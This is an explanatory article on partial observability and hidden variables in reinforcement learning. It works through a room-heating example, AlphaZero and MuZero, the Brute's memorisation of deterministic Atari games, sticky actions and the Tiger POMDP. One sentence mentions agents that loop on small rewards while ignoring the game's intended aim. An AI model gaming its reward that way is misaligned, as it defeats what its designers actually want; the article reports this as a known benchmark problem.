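# Partial observability and hidden variables in reinforcement learning: real environments compared with fully visible games

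## States, observations and hidden variables

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its best-known early successes were in chess, Go and Atari video games. Researchers have since applied the same methods to robots, heating systems and hospital records, where the program usually receives only part of the relevant information. The theory has exact terms for the missing information, and a very small example can explain most of them.

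Take a program that controls the heater in one room. Every ten minutes it receives a thermometer reading in whole degrees and switches the heater on or off for the next ten minutes. The room has a window without a sensor. Someone opens or shuts it in the morning and nobody touches it again that day. With the window shut, ten minutes of heating raises the temperature by one degree, and ten minutes without heating leaves it where it was. With the window open, heating only holds the temperature steady, and without heating the room loses a degree. (No real room is this tidy.)

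The program is the *agent* and everything outside it is the *environment*. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. So the thermometer and the heater belong to the environment, and only the switching decision belongs to the agent. At each time step the agent receives an *observation* (the reading) and picks an *action* (on or off). The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number that scores the result. Here the reward is minus the room's distance from 20 degrees at the end of the ten minutes, so a room at 20 scores 0 and a room at 18 scores −2.

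A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, such as "heat whenever the reading is below 20". In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, which may output a probability for each action instead of a single action.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

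The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and values closer to 1 give more weight to rewards in the distant future. The *value* of a situation is the average return from following a given policy from that point.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent follows the policy above, and the room starts at 18 degrees. If the window is shut, the room warms to 19 (reward −1), then to 20 (reward 0), and stays there, so the return is −1. If the window is open, the heater runs all day but the room stays at 18, so the reward is −2 every ten minutes and the return is close to −20. The thermometer reads 18 at the start in both cases. If the window is open on one morning in ten, the average return from a reading of 18 is about −2.9, which doesn't match the return on either kind of day.

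### The Markov property

The *state* is everything about the environment's current condition that, together with the next action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. In the example, it consists of the temperature and the position of the window. The state has the *Markov property*, which means that once the current state and action are known, knowing the past does not improve predictions of the future.

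Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ)

The Markov property holds when the probability of the next state and reward, given only the current state S and action A, equals the probability given the whole history, for every possible history.

The temperature alone fails this test because earlier readings can improve the prediction. Suppose the reading is 18 and the heater goes on. The next reading could be 18 or 19, and the previous ten minutes can show which. If the heater was on then and the temperature did not rise, the window is open and the reading will stay at 18. Once the description includes the window's position, the earlier readings no longer help. This is why Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on how the state is described, not as a property that only some processes have.

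A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a decision problem in which the agent receives the full state at every step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each transition between states under each action, and a rule for rewards. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so an algorithm can compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, without tracing every future to its end. In the room with the open window, the return of −20 equals −2 plus 0.9 times −20. Almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values, and this shortcut is exact only if the Markov property holds, meaning that the description of the next state leaves out nothing that matters.

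A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process with an observation function, which gives the probability of each possible observation given the action just taken and the resulting state. The framework goes back to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence.

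The observation function can represent observations that are incomplete, noisy or both. In a room at 18 degrees, an accurate thermometer always reads 18, but the reading doesn't show whether the window is open. An inaccurate thermometer might read 17 or 19 in the same room, so its readings are noisy as well as incomplete. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building, where different places can look the same and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. An MDP is the special case in which every observation identifies the state with certainty.

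The room's temperature and window position together still obey the Markov property, but the sequence of readings does not. To act well, an agent has to use its past observations and actions to make up for what the current reading leaves out. The classical way to do this is to maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. The agent can also act to gain information. For example, it can run the heater for ten minutes, which warms the room only if the window is shut, and infer the window's position from whether the reading rises. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the POMDP framework has no separate class of information-gathering actions, because in general every action both changes the world and yields information.

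### Hidden state, delay and confounding

A *hidden variable* is any quantity that affects the outcome but that the learner doesn't receive. People use the phrase for several different problems and tend to confuse it with delay. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), a Cambridge thesis on agents that must handle new tasks and environments without practice, groups three things under one "observability constraint": limited sensors, physics that change between data collection and use, and rewards that arrive late. A remedy for one of these often does nothing for another, though the list may be a fair summary of what makes real environments difficult. Variations on the heater example show how the three differ.

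The room described so far has **state that is unobserved while acting**. The heater works within ten minutes, so its effect is not delayed. Because the agent gathers its own experience, it can also avoid misjudging the heater's average effect. If it switches the heater by coin toss over many days and compares the results, it will correctly find that heating makes an average difference of one degree, even though it has no data on the window. But it still cannot tell whether the window is open or shut when it chooses whether to heat.

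Delayed effects can make learning harder even when the agent receives the full state. Suppose the window has a sensor, a hot-water radiator that takes forty minutes to warm up replaces the heater, and a gauge measures the water temperature. The agent now receives the full state, and the problem is an ordinary MDP, because MDPs allow for delayed reward. But when the room warms at ten o'clock, the cause may be any of several earlier switchings, and working out which of them deserves the credit is the problem of *credit assignment*. Without the water gauge, the delay would also create some hidden state, because the agent couldn't observe the heat already on its way, though it could reconstruct much of it from its own recent actions.

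Readings can also be late. *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag*, a technical note in operations research, deals with information that arrives one step behind. The present state is then hidden, but the note identifies this as a case where the ordinary MDP method still applies, which is not true of imperfect observation in general. The method works here because the agent knows the previous state and the action it has taken since, and by the Markov property these determine the probabilities of the present state.

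**Confounders in data that someone else produced.** Keep the window sensor, go back to the fast heater, and take away the agent's chance to experiment. It must learn from a log that a caretaker left behind, which lists temperatures and heater settings. Nobody wrote down the window. The caretaker could see it, though, and mostly heated when it was open. Say the log covers 100 ten-minute periods with the window open, in 90 of which the heater was on, and 100 with the window shut, in 10 of which it was on:

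| Heater in the log | Periods with window open | Periods with window shut | Average change in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 90 (no change) | 10 (+1 degree each) | +0.1 degrees |
| Off | 10 (−1 degree each) | 90 (no change) | −0.1 degrees |

Heating makes a difference of one degree whether the window is open or shut, but the estimate from the log is 0.2 degrees. The window is a *confounder*, a cause of both the recorded action and the outcome. Ten more years of the same log would make the estimate more precise but no closer to one degree, because the caretaker's choices depended on the window, which the log does not record. The agent that tossed a coin avoided this error because nothing outside its own record influenced its choices.

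The state of the window can therefore be missing from what the agent observes today, from what somebody recorded years ago, or from both. A window sensor solves the problem in the original room, but it doesn't help with the slow radiator and can't add the missing data to the caretaker's old log. Real cases often combine all three problems. For example, a doctor chooses a treatment based on something that never enters the record, the drug takes days to work, and the next patient's condition can be only partly measured.

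### Dice and hidden cards

A problem can involve chance and still be fully observable. Suppose the heater fails to light one time in five. The agent cannot predict the next temperature with certainty, but it can still observe the whole current state, so the problem remains an MDP. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an MDP allows a great deal of uncertainty about what an action will do but none about the current state. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* represents uncertain effects in the transition probabilities and whatever the agent cannot observe in the observation probabilities.

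A game has *perfect information* if every player, when about to move, knows everything that has happened so far, including the results of chance. Chess and Go have perfect information. Backgammon does too, despite its dice, because both players see the board and every roll, and the next roll has not happened yet. Poker does not, because players cannot see the cards their opponents have already been dealt.

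(The undealt cards in poker are a borderline case. Their order is fixed once someone has shuffled, but no player knows it or can act on it, so a model can treat the next card as a fresh draw, much like a roll of the dice. The opponent's hand is different because the opponent bets on it.)

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, states that in chess and Go the observation is equivalent to the state and the best policy needs no history. The survey calls partial observability "incomplete information", which can be confusing because game theorists usually reserve that term for players who do not know each other's aims or payoffs. Problems with perfect information can still be hard. Sutton and Barto mention Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still fail to solve.

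### Why games might be different

Jeen asks why reinforcement learning can control a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, but not his central heating. Hidden variables, such as whether a window is open, are one possible explanation, but Jeen starts with the amount of data these methods need. Hard problems typically take billions of interactions, far more than anyone could collect in a real building, so every success has depended on a simulator whose output is practically indistinguishable from the real thing. A game's rules already define its simulator, but he thinks nobody can afford to build one for most real problems.

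Games with hidden information give that answer some support. Jeen lists poker, the strategy game StarCraft and the negotiation game Diplomacy among those in which programs have beaten expert humans, and players lack some information in all three. Full visibility is therefore not necessary for success. It does not seem sufficient either, since Luo and colleagues point to a growing literature on agents that reach superhuman scores on one benchmark and then fail badly after minor changes to the environment.

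Real environments are difficult to compare with a game like Go because Go gives the agent several advantages at once. The state is visible and each move takes effect immediately. The agent learns from moves it chose itself, can practise for as long as its owners will pay for the computers, and finally plays under the same rules it trained on. A heating system, a hospital or a robot may lack any combination of these advantages. We therefore need to ask which of them makes a policy learned in a game dependable, and what happens to the policy without it.

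## Why board games and Atari games tie actions cleanly to effects

In chess and Go, the position is visible, the rules are fixed, and a program can practice as much as it needs by playing against itself. Three other properties make it easier to find out what an action does: nothing happens until a player moves, anyone can set up the same position again, and the rules determine who has won. Most Atari games have the same properties, or nearly, when they run on a computer instead of the original console. Being able to repeat a situation exactly is probably the most useful of these to a learning program, but it has also misled researchers about what their programs had learned.

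The Atari results in this field come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator. An agent receives the screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and collects points. The package became well known in 2015, when DQN (Deep Q-Network) reached human-level scores on a large share of the games. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action.

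### What the player can see

A photograph of a chessboard shows almost everything that matters, but not whether a king or rook has already moved, which decides whether castling is still legal. It also leaves out how often the same position has occurred (the third occurrence makes a draw) and how long the players have gone without a capture or a pawn move (fifty moves without either also make a draw). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, therefore supplied this information to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. Its chess input is 119 grids of numbers. Most show where the pieces stand now and where they stood in the previous seven positions. The others record repetitions, castling rights, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move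 and a few similar facts. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, the last 100 chess positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

An Atari screen shows less of the game's state than a board does. The console's 128 bytes of memory describe the game completely, but the agent receives only the picture. In Pong, one picture shows where the ball is but not its direction or speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard solution, which is to give the network the last four frames together, so that the ball's change of position reveals its velocity. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), which is mainly about a network with memory, reports no game that remained partially observable once the agent had four frames. *The act of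 remembering* (2020) deliberately made Pong partially observable for its experiments by giving the agent a single frame.

Some objects also flicker, because Atari's programmers could draw an object only in every second frame and rely on the slow-fading glow of a 1970s television to hide the gap. Agents usually receive two successive frames merged into one, which restores the missing objects. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) calls flickering the most benign form of partial observability in that environment. An Atari joystick action can also leave the screen unchanged, whereas every chess move changes the board. For Atari, MuZero therefore receives its last 32 actions along with the last 32 frames.

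### Rules, clock, score and data

The rules of an Atari cartridge are as fixed as those of chess, although the console had switches that altered the game. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, has eight modes and two difficulty levels. Until 2017 the Arcade Learning Environment offered only the default version of each game, so researchers trained and tested programs on that version. Machado and colleagues then added the others.

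A chess position also stays the same while a player thinks, even if a tournament clock limits the time. AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds over a chess move in training and up to a minute in matches, and the board didn't change in either case while it computed. A real Atari console draws about 60 frames a second whether or not anyone touches the joystick. The emulator computes the next frame only after it receives an action, so the game waits for a slow program, and a fast one can practise faster than real time. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, a software framework for this kind of research, measured DQN at about 800 frames a second while it learned Pong, roughly 13 times the speed of the console. Minecraft, StarCraft and the physical world around a robot keep changing while a program computes, as does an Atari game when a robot has to work the joystick.

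The score contains no measurement error. The rules of chess decide whether a final position is a win, a draw or a loss, and AlphaZero records the result as +1, 0 or −1. Atari points come from the game's own counter. In Go the program receives the result only at the end of the game, so it still has a credit assignment problem.

An exact score can still be the wrong target. Machado and colleagues note that agents in some games collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what people would regard as the aim. DQN training also reduces every reward to +1, 0 or −1, because games score on very different scales. An enemy worth 10 points then counts the same as one worth 200, so the agent is no longer maximising the original score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns.

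Lastly, the program generates its own data. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips. The record of these games has no hidden confounder like the window in the caretaker's log. AlphaZero's moves depend on the board, its network and random numbers that make it try moves it would otherwise neglect. The record contains the board, and the random numbers affect the game only through the move.

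### How AlphaZero compares moves

Suppose the agent in the heated room could rewind a morning, instead of comparing many mornings on which a coin toss decided whether to heat. It would heat the room from 18 degrees, then go back to the start and leave the heater off. The window would be in the same position both times, so the one-degree difference would be the heater's effect on that morning, and the agent wouldn't need to know that the window exists. This is impossible in a real room, but a program can return a board to an earlier position and try a different move.

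In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Every simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play through a growing tree of continuations, and the program applies the exact rules to work out the board after each move. At each position in the tree it picks the move for which this sum is highest:

Q + 1.25 · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far. P is the probability that the neural network assigns to the move. The small n counts the simulations that have tried this move, and N counts those that have tried any move from the same position. (The full formula, which Schrittwieser and colleagues give, contains another term, but with 800 simulations it raises the 1.25 to no more than about 1.29.)

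Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from some position and measures results on a scale from 0 to 1. One move has a probability of 0.4 and an average result of 0.55 after 60 tries, for a total of 0.63. Another has a probability of 0.1 and an average of 0.50 after only five tries, for a total of 0.71. The next simulation tries the second move because its total is higher, even though its average is lower, since five tries are weak evidence.

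When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates the final result from there, and the program includes that estimate in the average for each move that led to the position. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the true result under the rules instead. After all 800 simulations, AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often they tried each one.

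The finished game then trains the network, which has two outputs: a list of move probabilities **p** and a predicted result v. Training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game and **π** is the share of simulations that went to each move. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. A better network makes the next search more accurate, and the more accurate search provides better targets for the network.

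AlphaZero's search measures a move's effect directly, in the sense that it changes only the move. It also computes the resulting board exactly. But the value of that board is usually an estimate, which assumes that the opponent will reply much as AlphaZero would. These estimates are nearly worthless early in training, and they improve because every game ends in a result that the rules determine.

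In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest chess program of 2016, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture can master three such different games, and puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10⁷¹ in shogi. Shogi ties actions to effects as cleanly as chess does, and AlphaZero passed the leading shogi program after less than two hours of training, while it needed four hours to pass Stockfish. The two opponents were not equally strong, so this is a loose comparison, but shogi's far larger number of positions clearly did not slow the learning down much.

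### Searching without the rulebook

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute the next board, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero searches without the rules. It is given the legal moves for the real position on the board, but beyond that position it relies on a model learned from its own games.

The model has three parts. The first turns recent observations into a set of numbers, an internal description of the position. The second takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next description. The third estimates the move probabilities and the final result, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero can then search as AlphaZero does, except that each step forward is a prediction. The description need not match the real board, as long as it leads to correct predictions of rewards, moves and results.

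In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. With ten seconds a move, a hundred times what it had in training, the trained program still played as well as a search that used the exact rules. So a program can choose moves without exact replay, provided it has learned the rules well enough to simulate the replay.

That condition is easier to meet in games than elsewhere. MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events for future work and said their method doesn't directly address games such as poker. The main Atari version also learned from 20 billion frames in twelve hours of training, while a real console would take about ten years to play that many.

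In Atari, extra search improved MuZero's play only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Its designers suspect that its learned model was less accurate there than in Go. Machado and colleagues show how such errors build up in an early model that learned to predict the whole screen in Freeway. After 15 steps the mistakes were small. But once the chicken had crossed the road, the model failed to add the point or return the chicken to the start, and by step 120 cars were disappearing. MuZero avoids some of these errors because it doesn't have to predict the screen.

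Search helped MuZero learn. When its designers replaced the search-based training with the kind of learning that DQN uses, MuZero improved more slowly on Ms. Pac-Man and ended with a much lower score. They ran this comparison on only one game, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is in general.

### The Brute

A program can also score well without understanding the game, by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator starts each game in the same state, so in almost all the games the same sequence of joystick actions produces the same screens and score every time.

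Some of the developers of the Arcade Learning Environment built a program called the Brute to show how far a program can exploit this. It stores every game as a path through a tree, in which each branch is an action and each node represents everything that has happened since the start. When a game ends, it works back along the path and updates the best total known to be reachable from each node. In the next game it follows the best path found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better path nearby. The more often it has passed a node, the less it experiments there.

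The Brute stores the screens as part of its history but uses them only as labels. It doesn't represent objects such as a ball or an enemy, and what it learns at one node doesn't affect any other node, even if the two screens look nearly the same. In a deterministic game the labels are redundant because the actions already determine what will appear, so the Brute effectively plays without using the screen.

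Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 evaluation in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own test, they used five games, trained for 50 million frames per game and averaged the score over the last 100 episodes. The Brute scored highest on two of the five games, Asterix and Space Invaders, ahead of both DQN and a simpler learning method with hand-designed features. Machado and colleagues explain its success by saying that single actions matter little in most Atari games, so a program can get far by sticking to one promising sequence of actions.

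### Sticky actions

To catch programs of this kind, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. On every frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen:

Aₜ = a with probability 0.75, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability 0.25

where a is the agent's choice and A is the action the emulator executes. The disturbance is milder than it may sound. Each choice in these experiments lasted five frames, and the emulator drew again on every frame until the new action got through. Three times in four the new action began on time, it was usually only a frame or two late otherwise, and the emulator skipped it completely about once in a thousand choices.

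Small delays are still enough to wreck a memorised game. A sequence that changes action 20 times will run with its original timing about once in 300 attempts. As soon as a delay alters the screen, the Brute is at a node that it may never have visited, with nothing to go on. Machado and colleagues repeated their five-game experiment with sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, no stickiness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no stickiness | DQN, sticky actions |
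|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the original version of Asterix, the Brute scored twice as high as DQN. On the changed version, the Brute lost about 96% of its score, while DQN lost 11%, which is less than the standard deviation between its training runs. DQN's scores on Seaquest and Space Invaders rose slightly. A high score in a repeatable game therefore doesn't show that a policy responds to what is on the screen.

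The table doesn't quite prove that DQN's policies were robust, though. Both programs trained afresh under sticky actions, so the figures show that DQN can learn a responsive policy when the game requires one. They don't show how a DQN policy trained in the repeatable version would have performed if the delays had been added later.

In 2015 Hausknecht and Stone, whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce, tested agents whose neural networks had developed by simulated evolution. Agents that had evolved in the deterministic games scored markedly lower under mild randomness. Those that had evolved with some randomness did worse in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions varied. So a neural network with full access to the screen can also end up memorising if nothing in training penalises it.

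Chess is as deterministic as Atari, so a program could in principle memorise a win against an opponent that always gave the same replies. AlphaZero had little opportunity to do this because it trained against itself, which meant its opponent kept changing, and random numbers varied the play of both sides. Silver and colleagues also started matches against Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won those matches too. It had often played these openings in training, but it could not have played whole games from them by repeating memorised moves.

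Researchers had tried other ways to stop memorisation, such as starting each game with a random number of idle frames or from a position that a human player had reached. Machado and colleagues found that programs like the Brute still do well under both methods, because everything after the start remains repeatable. In Freeway, the idle frames have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones breaks the repetition but can be unfair. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop can lose the player a life. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by releasing the joystick before it reaches the edge, because the old action will probably not continue for long.

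Castro and colleagues made sticky actions the default in Dopamine. In their tests the change usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, outscored DQN with or without it. But in Seaquest, the four programs they tested ranked differently under Dopamine's defaults than under the originally published settings. The two sets of settings also differed in several other ways, so sticky actions may not be the reason.

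Sticky actions also add a hidden variable to games that had almost none. The agent chooses an action, but the emulator doesn't report which action it executed. Since the executed action may repeat on the next frame, it becomes part of the state. The agent can often infer it from the screen, unless the action has no visible effect. If the submarine in Seaquest keeps moving left after the agent has chosen right, for example, the old action is still running. Machado and colleagues deliberately kept the problem small by making the executed action depend only on the agent's current choice and the previously executed action. DQN's scores suggest that four frames are enough to handle it. Strictly speaking, though, even an agent that could read all 128 bytes of the console's memory might now be missing part of the state.

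## What hidden state does to a learned policy

The hidden window in the heated room is harder to work around than sticky actions. Suppose a day starts with the thermometer at the target of 20 degrees. If the window is open, the heater has to run, or the room drops to 19 and further heating can only hold it there. If the window is shut, the heater has to stay off, or the room climbs to 21 and stays there. The next reading reveals the window's position, but by then the mistake can't be corrected. Either mistake loses a point every ten minutes for the rest of the day, for a return of about −10.

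*State aliasing* occurs when different states produce the same observation, so the agent cannot tell them apart from that observation. A *memoryless policy*, which uses only the current observation, has to treat such states alike. With this policy, the office robot that Kaelbling and colleagues describe would have to turn the same way at every junction that looks the same.

### One value for two states

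A learning algorithm that treats the reading as the state stores a single value for each action at 20 degrees. If the window is open on one morning in ten, leaving the heater off is worth 0 on nine mornings and −10 on the other, an average of −1. Heating is worth −9 on average. The agent learns to leave the heater off, which is the best it can do without more information, but is the wrong action when the window is open.

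In spring people might open the window on seven mornings in ten. The averages become −7 for leaving the heater off and −3 for heating, so heating is now the better action. The heater and the thermometer still work as before, and a reading of 20 looks the same. A policy that learned its values in winter will now be wrong on most mornings.

The average also depends on the agent's behaviour. Suppose the room starts at 18 degrees on each of ten days, the window is open on one of them, and the agent takes sixty readings a day. Under the policy "heat below 20", the room warms up after one reading of 18 on each day with the window shut, but stays at 18 all day with it open. This gives nine readings of 18 with the window shut and sixty with it open. Under the policy "heat below 18", the room stays at 18 all day with the window shut, but drops to 17 after one reading with it open. This gives 540 readings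 of 18 with the window shut and one with it open. A reading of 18 is therefore good evidence of an open window under the first policy, but almost proves that the window is shut under the second. An agent that changes its policy as it learns keeps changing what its observations indicate about the hidden state.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what standard algorithms do in this situation. Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, stores a value Q for each pair of observation X and action a. Singh and colleagues proved that it settles on the solution of

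Q(X, a) = Σₛ P(s | X, a) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s, a) · max Q(X′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. P(s | X, a) is the share of occasions on which the true state was s when the agent observed X and took action a. (The proof assumes that the agent explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, and that it never loses access to any state for good.) In an MDP each observation corresponds to one state, so these shares drop out and every such exploration policy leads to the same values. With aliasing they stay in the formula, and two agents that explore differently can end up with different values for the same environment.

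The errors also spread to observations that are not aliased. In one of their examples, two places that the agent can tell apart lead to two rooms that look the same. One room gives 2 points and the other gives none. If the agent visits both equally often, an algorithm that learns one step at a time gives the rooms a shared value of 1. It then rates the two earlier places as equally good, even though one always leads to the 2 points and the other never does. Averaging complete returns avoids this error, because the 2 points then count directly towards the place that led to them.

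To the learner, aliasing looks like chance. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of modified Atari games, split the variance of the next state s′, given an observation o and an action a, into two parts:

Var(s′ | o, a) = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a])

The first term is real randomness, which would remain even if the agent knew the state s. The rest comes from not knowing the state. If the room is at 18, the heater is on and the window is open one time in ten, the next temperature has a variance of 0.09, all of it due to aliasing. If the window is shut but the heater fails one time in ten, the variance is also 0.09, but all of it is real randomness. No one could tell the two rooms apart from single readings, but remembering earlier readings helps only in the room with the hidden window.

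### The belief update

An agent that knows how its environment works can use its memory in the best possible way by keeping a belief. After each action a and observation o, it computes the new probability of every state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum gives the probability that the environment is now in s′, before the agent takes the new observation into account. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of that observation in state s′, so multiplying by it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

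Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary squares, each with probability 1/3. After it moves east and does not find the goal, its belief is 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east without finding the goal, its belief for the fourth square rises to 0.74. The agent has seen the same blank square three times, but it now has a fairly good idea of where it is.

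The belief contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future, so the sequence of beliefs has the Markov property. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. The drawback is that even two hidden states give infinitely many possible beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1.

### The Tiger problem

The standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a 1-point penalty, and hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

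Suppose the agent hears growls from the left and considers opening the right-hand door:

| Growls so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average payoff from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Right, then left | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, left | 0.99 | +9.4 |

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the belief update only has to account for the growls. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is behind the left door is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or about 6.7.

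After one growl, the agent has a good guess about where the tiger is, but acting on that guess would still lose points on average. The agent must therefore account for how likely the guess is to be wrong, as well as which state is most likely.

The latest growl is the same in the last four rows of the table, so a memoryless policy has to respond to all four in the same way, whether opening the door is worth −45 or +9.4. It also cannot tell when a sound is meaningless because a door has just been opened. In this game, that sound comes from either side with equal probability. Any memoryless policy that sometimes opens a door loses at least 6.5 points per door on average, so the best one listens forever and loses 1 point each time.

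With memory the game becomes profitable. Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best policy is to listen until one side is ahead by two growls. This takes about 2.7 listens on average, so each door earns 6.7 − 2.7, or about 4 points. Listening never earns anything by itself and doesn't change what is behind the doors. Its whole value lies in the better decision that follows. (Waiting for a lead of three growls would earn more per door, about 5.2 points, but it takes longer, and the average per move falls from 1.08 to 0.98.)

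The agent can follow this policy by keeping a running count of left growls minus right growls, without tracking the exact belief. A recurrent network could in principle learn to keep such a count, because it carries numbers forward from one step to the next. An agent with worse hearing needs more memory. If growls come from the correct side only 65% of the time, it needs a lead of five. Kaelbling and colleagues note that there is no known way to use the size of a problem to limit how much memory its best policy will need.

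### When a coin toss beats any fixed rule

Every MDP has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one. Singh and colleagues show with two states that this fails for memoryless policies under aliasing. In their example, adapted here to a payoff of 1 point, two rooms look identical and each has buttons A and B. In the first room, pressing B earns a point and moves the agent to the other room, while pressing A loses a point and leaves the agent where it is. In the second room, the buttons' effects are swapped.

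An agent that always presses A earns at most one point before it gets stuck in the first room, where it loses a point at every step. With γ at 0.9, its return is −8 at best. Always pressing B is no better. An agent that chooses between A and B by tossing a coin wins and loses equally often, so its average return is 0. Kaelbling and colleagues note that agents following fixed rules from observations to actions tend to get trapped in loops, which randomness can break.

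Choosing at random still earns much less than acting on more information. An agent that could see which room it was in would earn 10. One that alternated between A and B would earn at least 8, although it would need to remember which button it pressed last. Raising the points at stake from 1 to 1,000 multiplies all these gaps by 1,000, so confusing only two states can reduce the total reward by an arbitrarily large amount. Singh and colleagues therefore call it unfounded to hope that ordinary algorithms will do only slightly worse when the state is slightly hidden.

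Aliasing also makes it unclear which policy is best. In an MDP, one policy can be best from every state at once. Singh and colleagues give examples with aliasing in which any change that raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another, and they recommend judging memoryless policies by average reward per step instead.

### How hard the general problem is

Computing the best policy is difficult even with a complete and correct model of the environment. A plan for the Tiger problem must specify a first action and a follow-up for each growl the agent might hear. There are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two steps, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Most of them are useless, and Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the two-step plans are best for some belief about where the tiger is. Their method finds the useful plans without listing all the others, but even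 the number of useful plans can become too large to handle.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, summarise the formal results. Planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists believe such problems can take exponential time. Planning is easier when restricted to memoryless policies, but still NP-hard. Over an unlimited number of steps, some questions are undecidable. For example, no program can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given goal with more than a chosen probability. With discounting, distant rewards count for little, so a long enough finite plan can come as close as desired to the best return.

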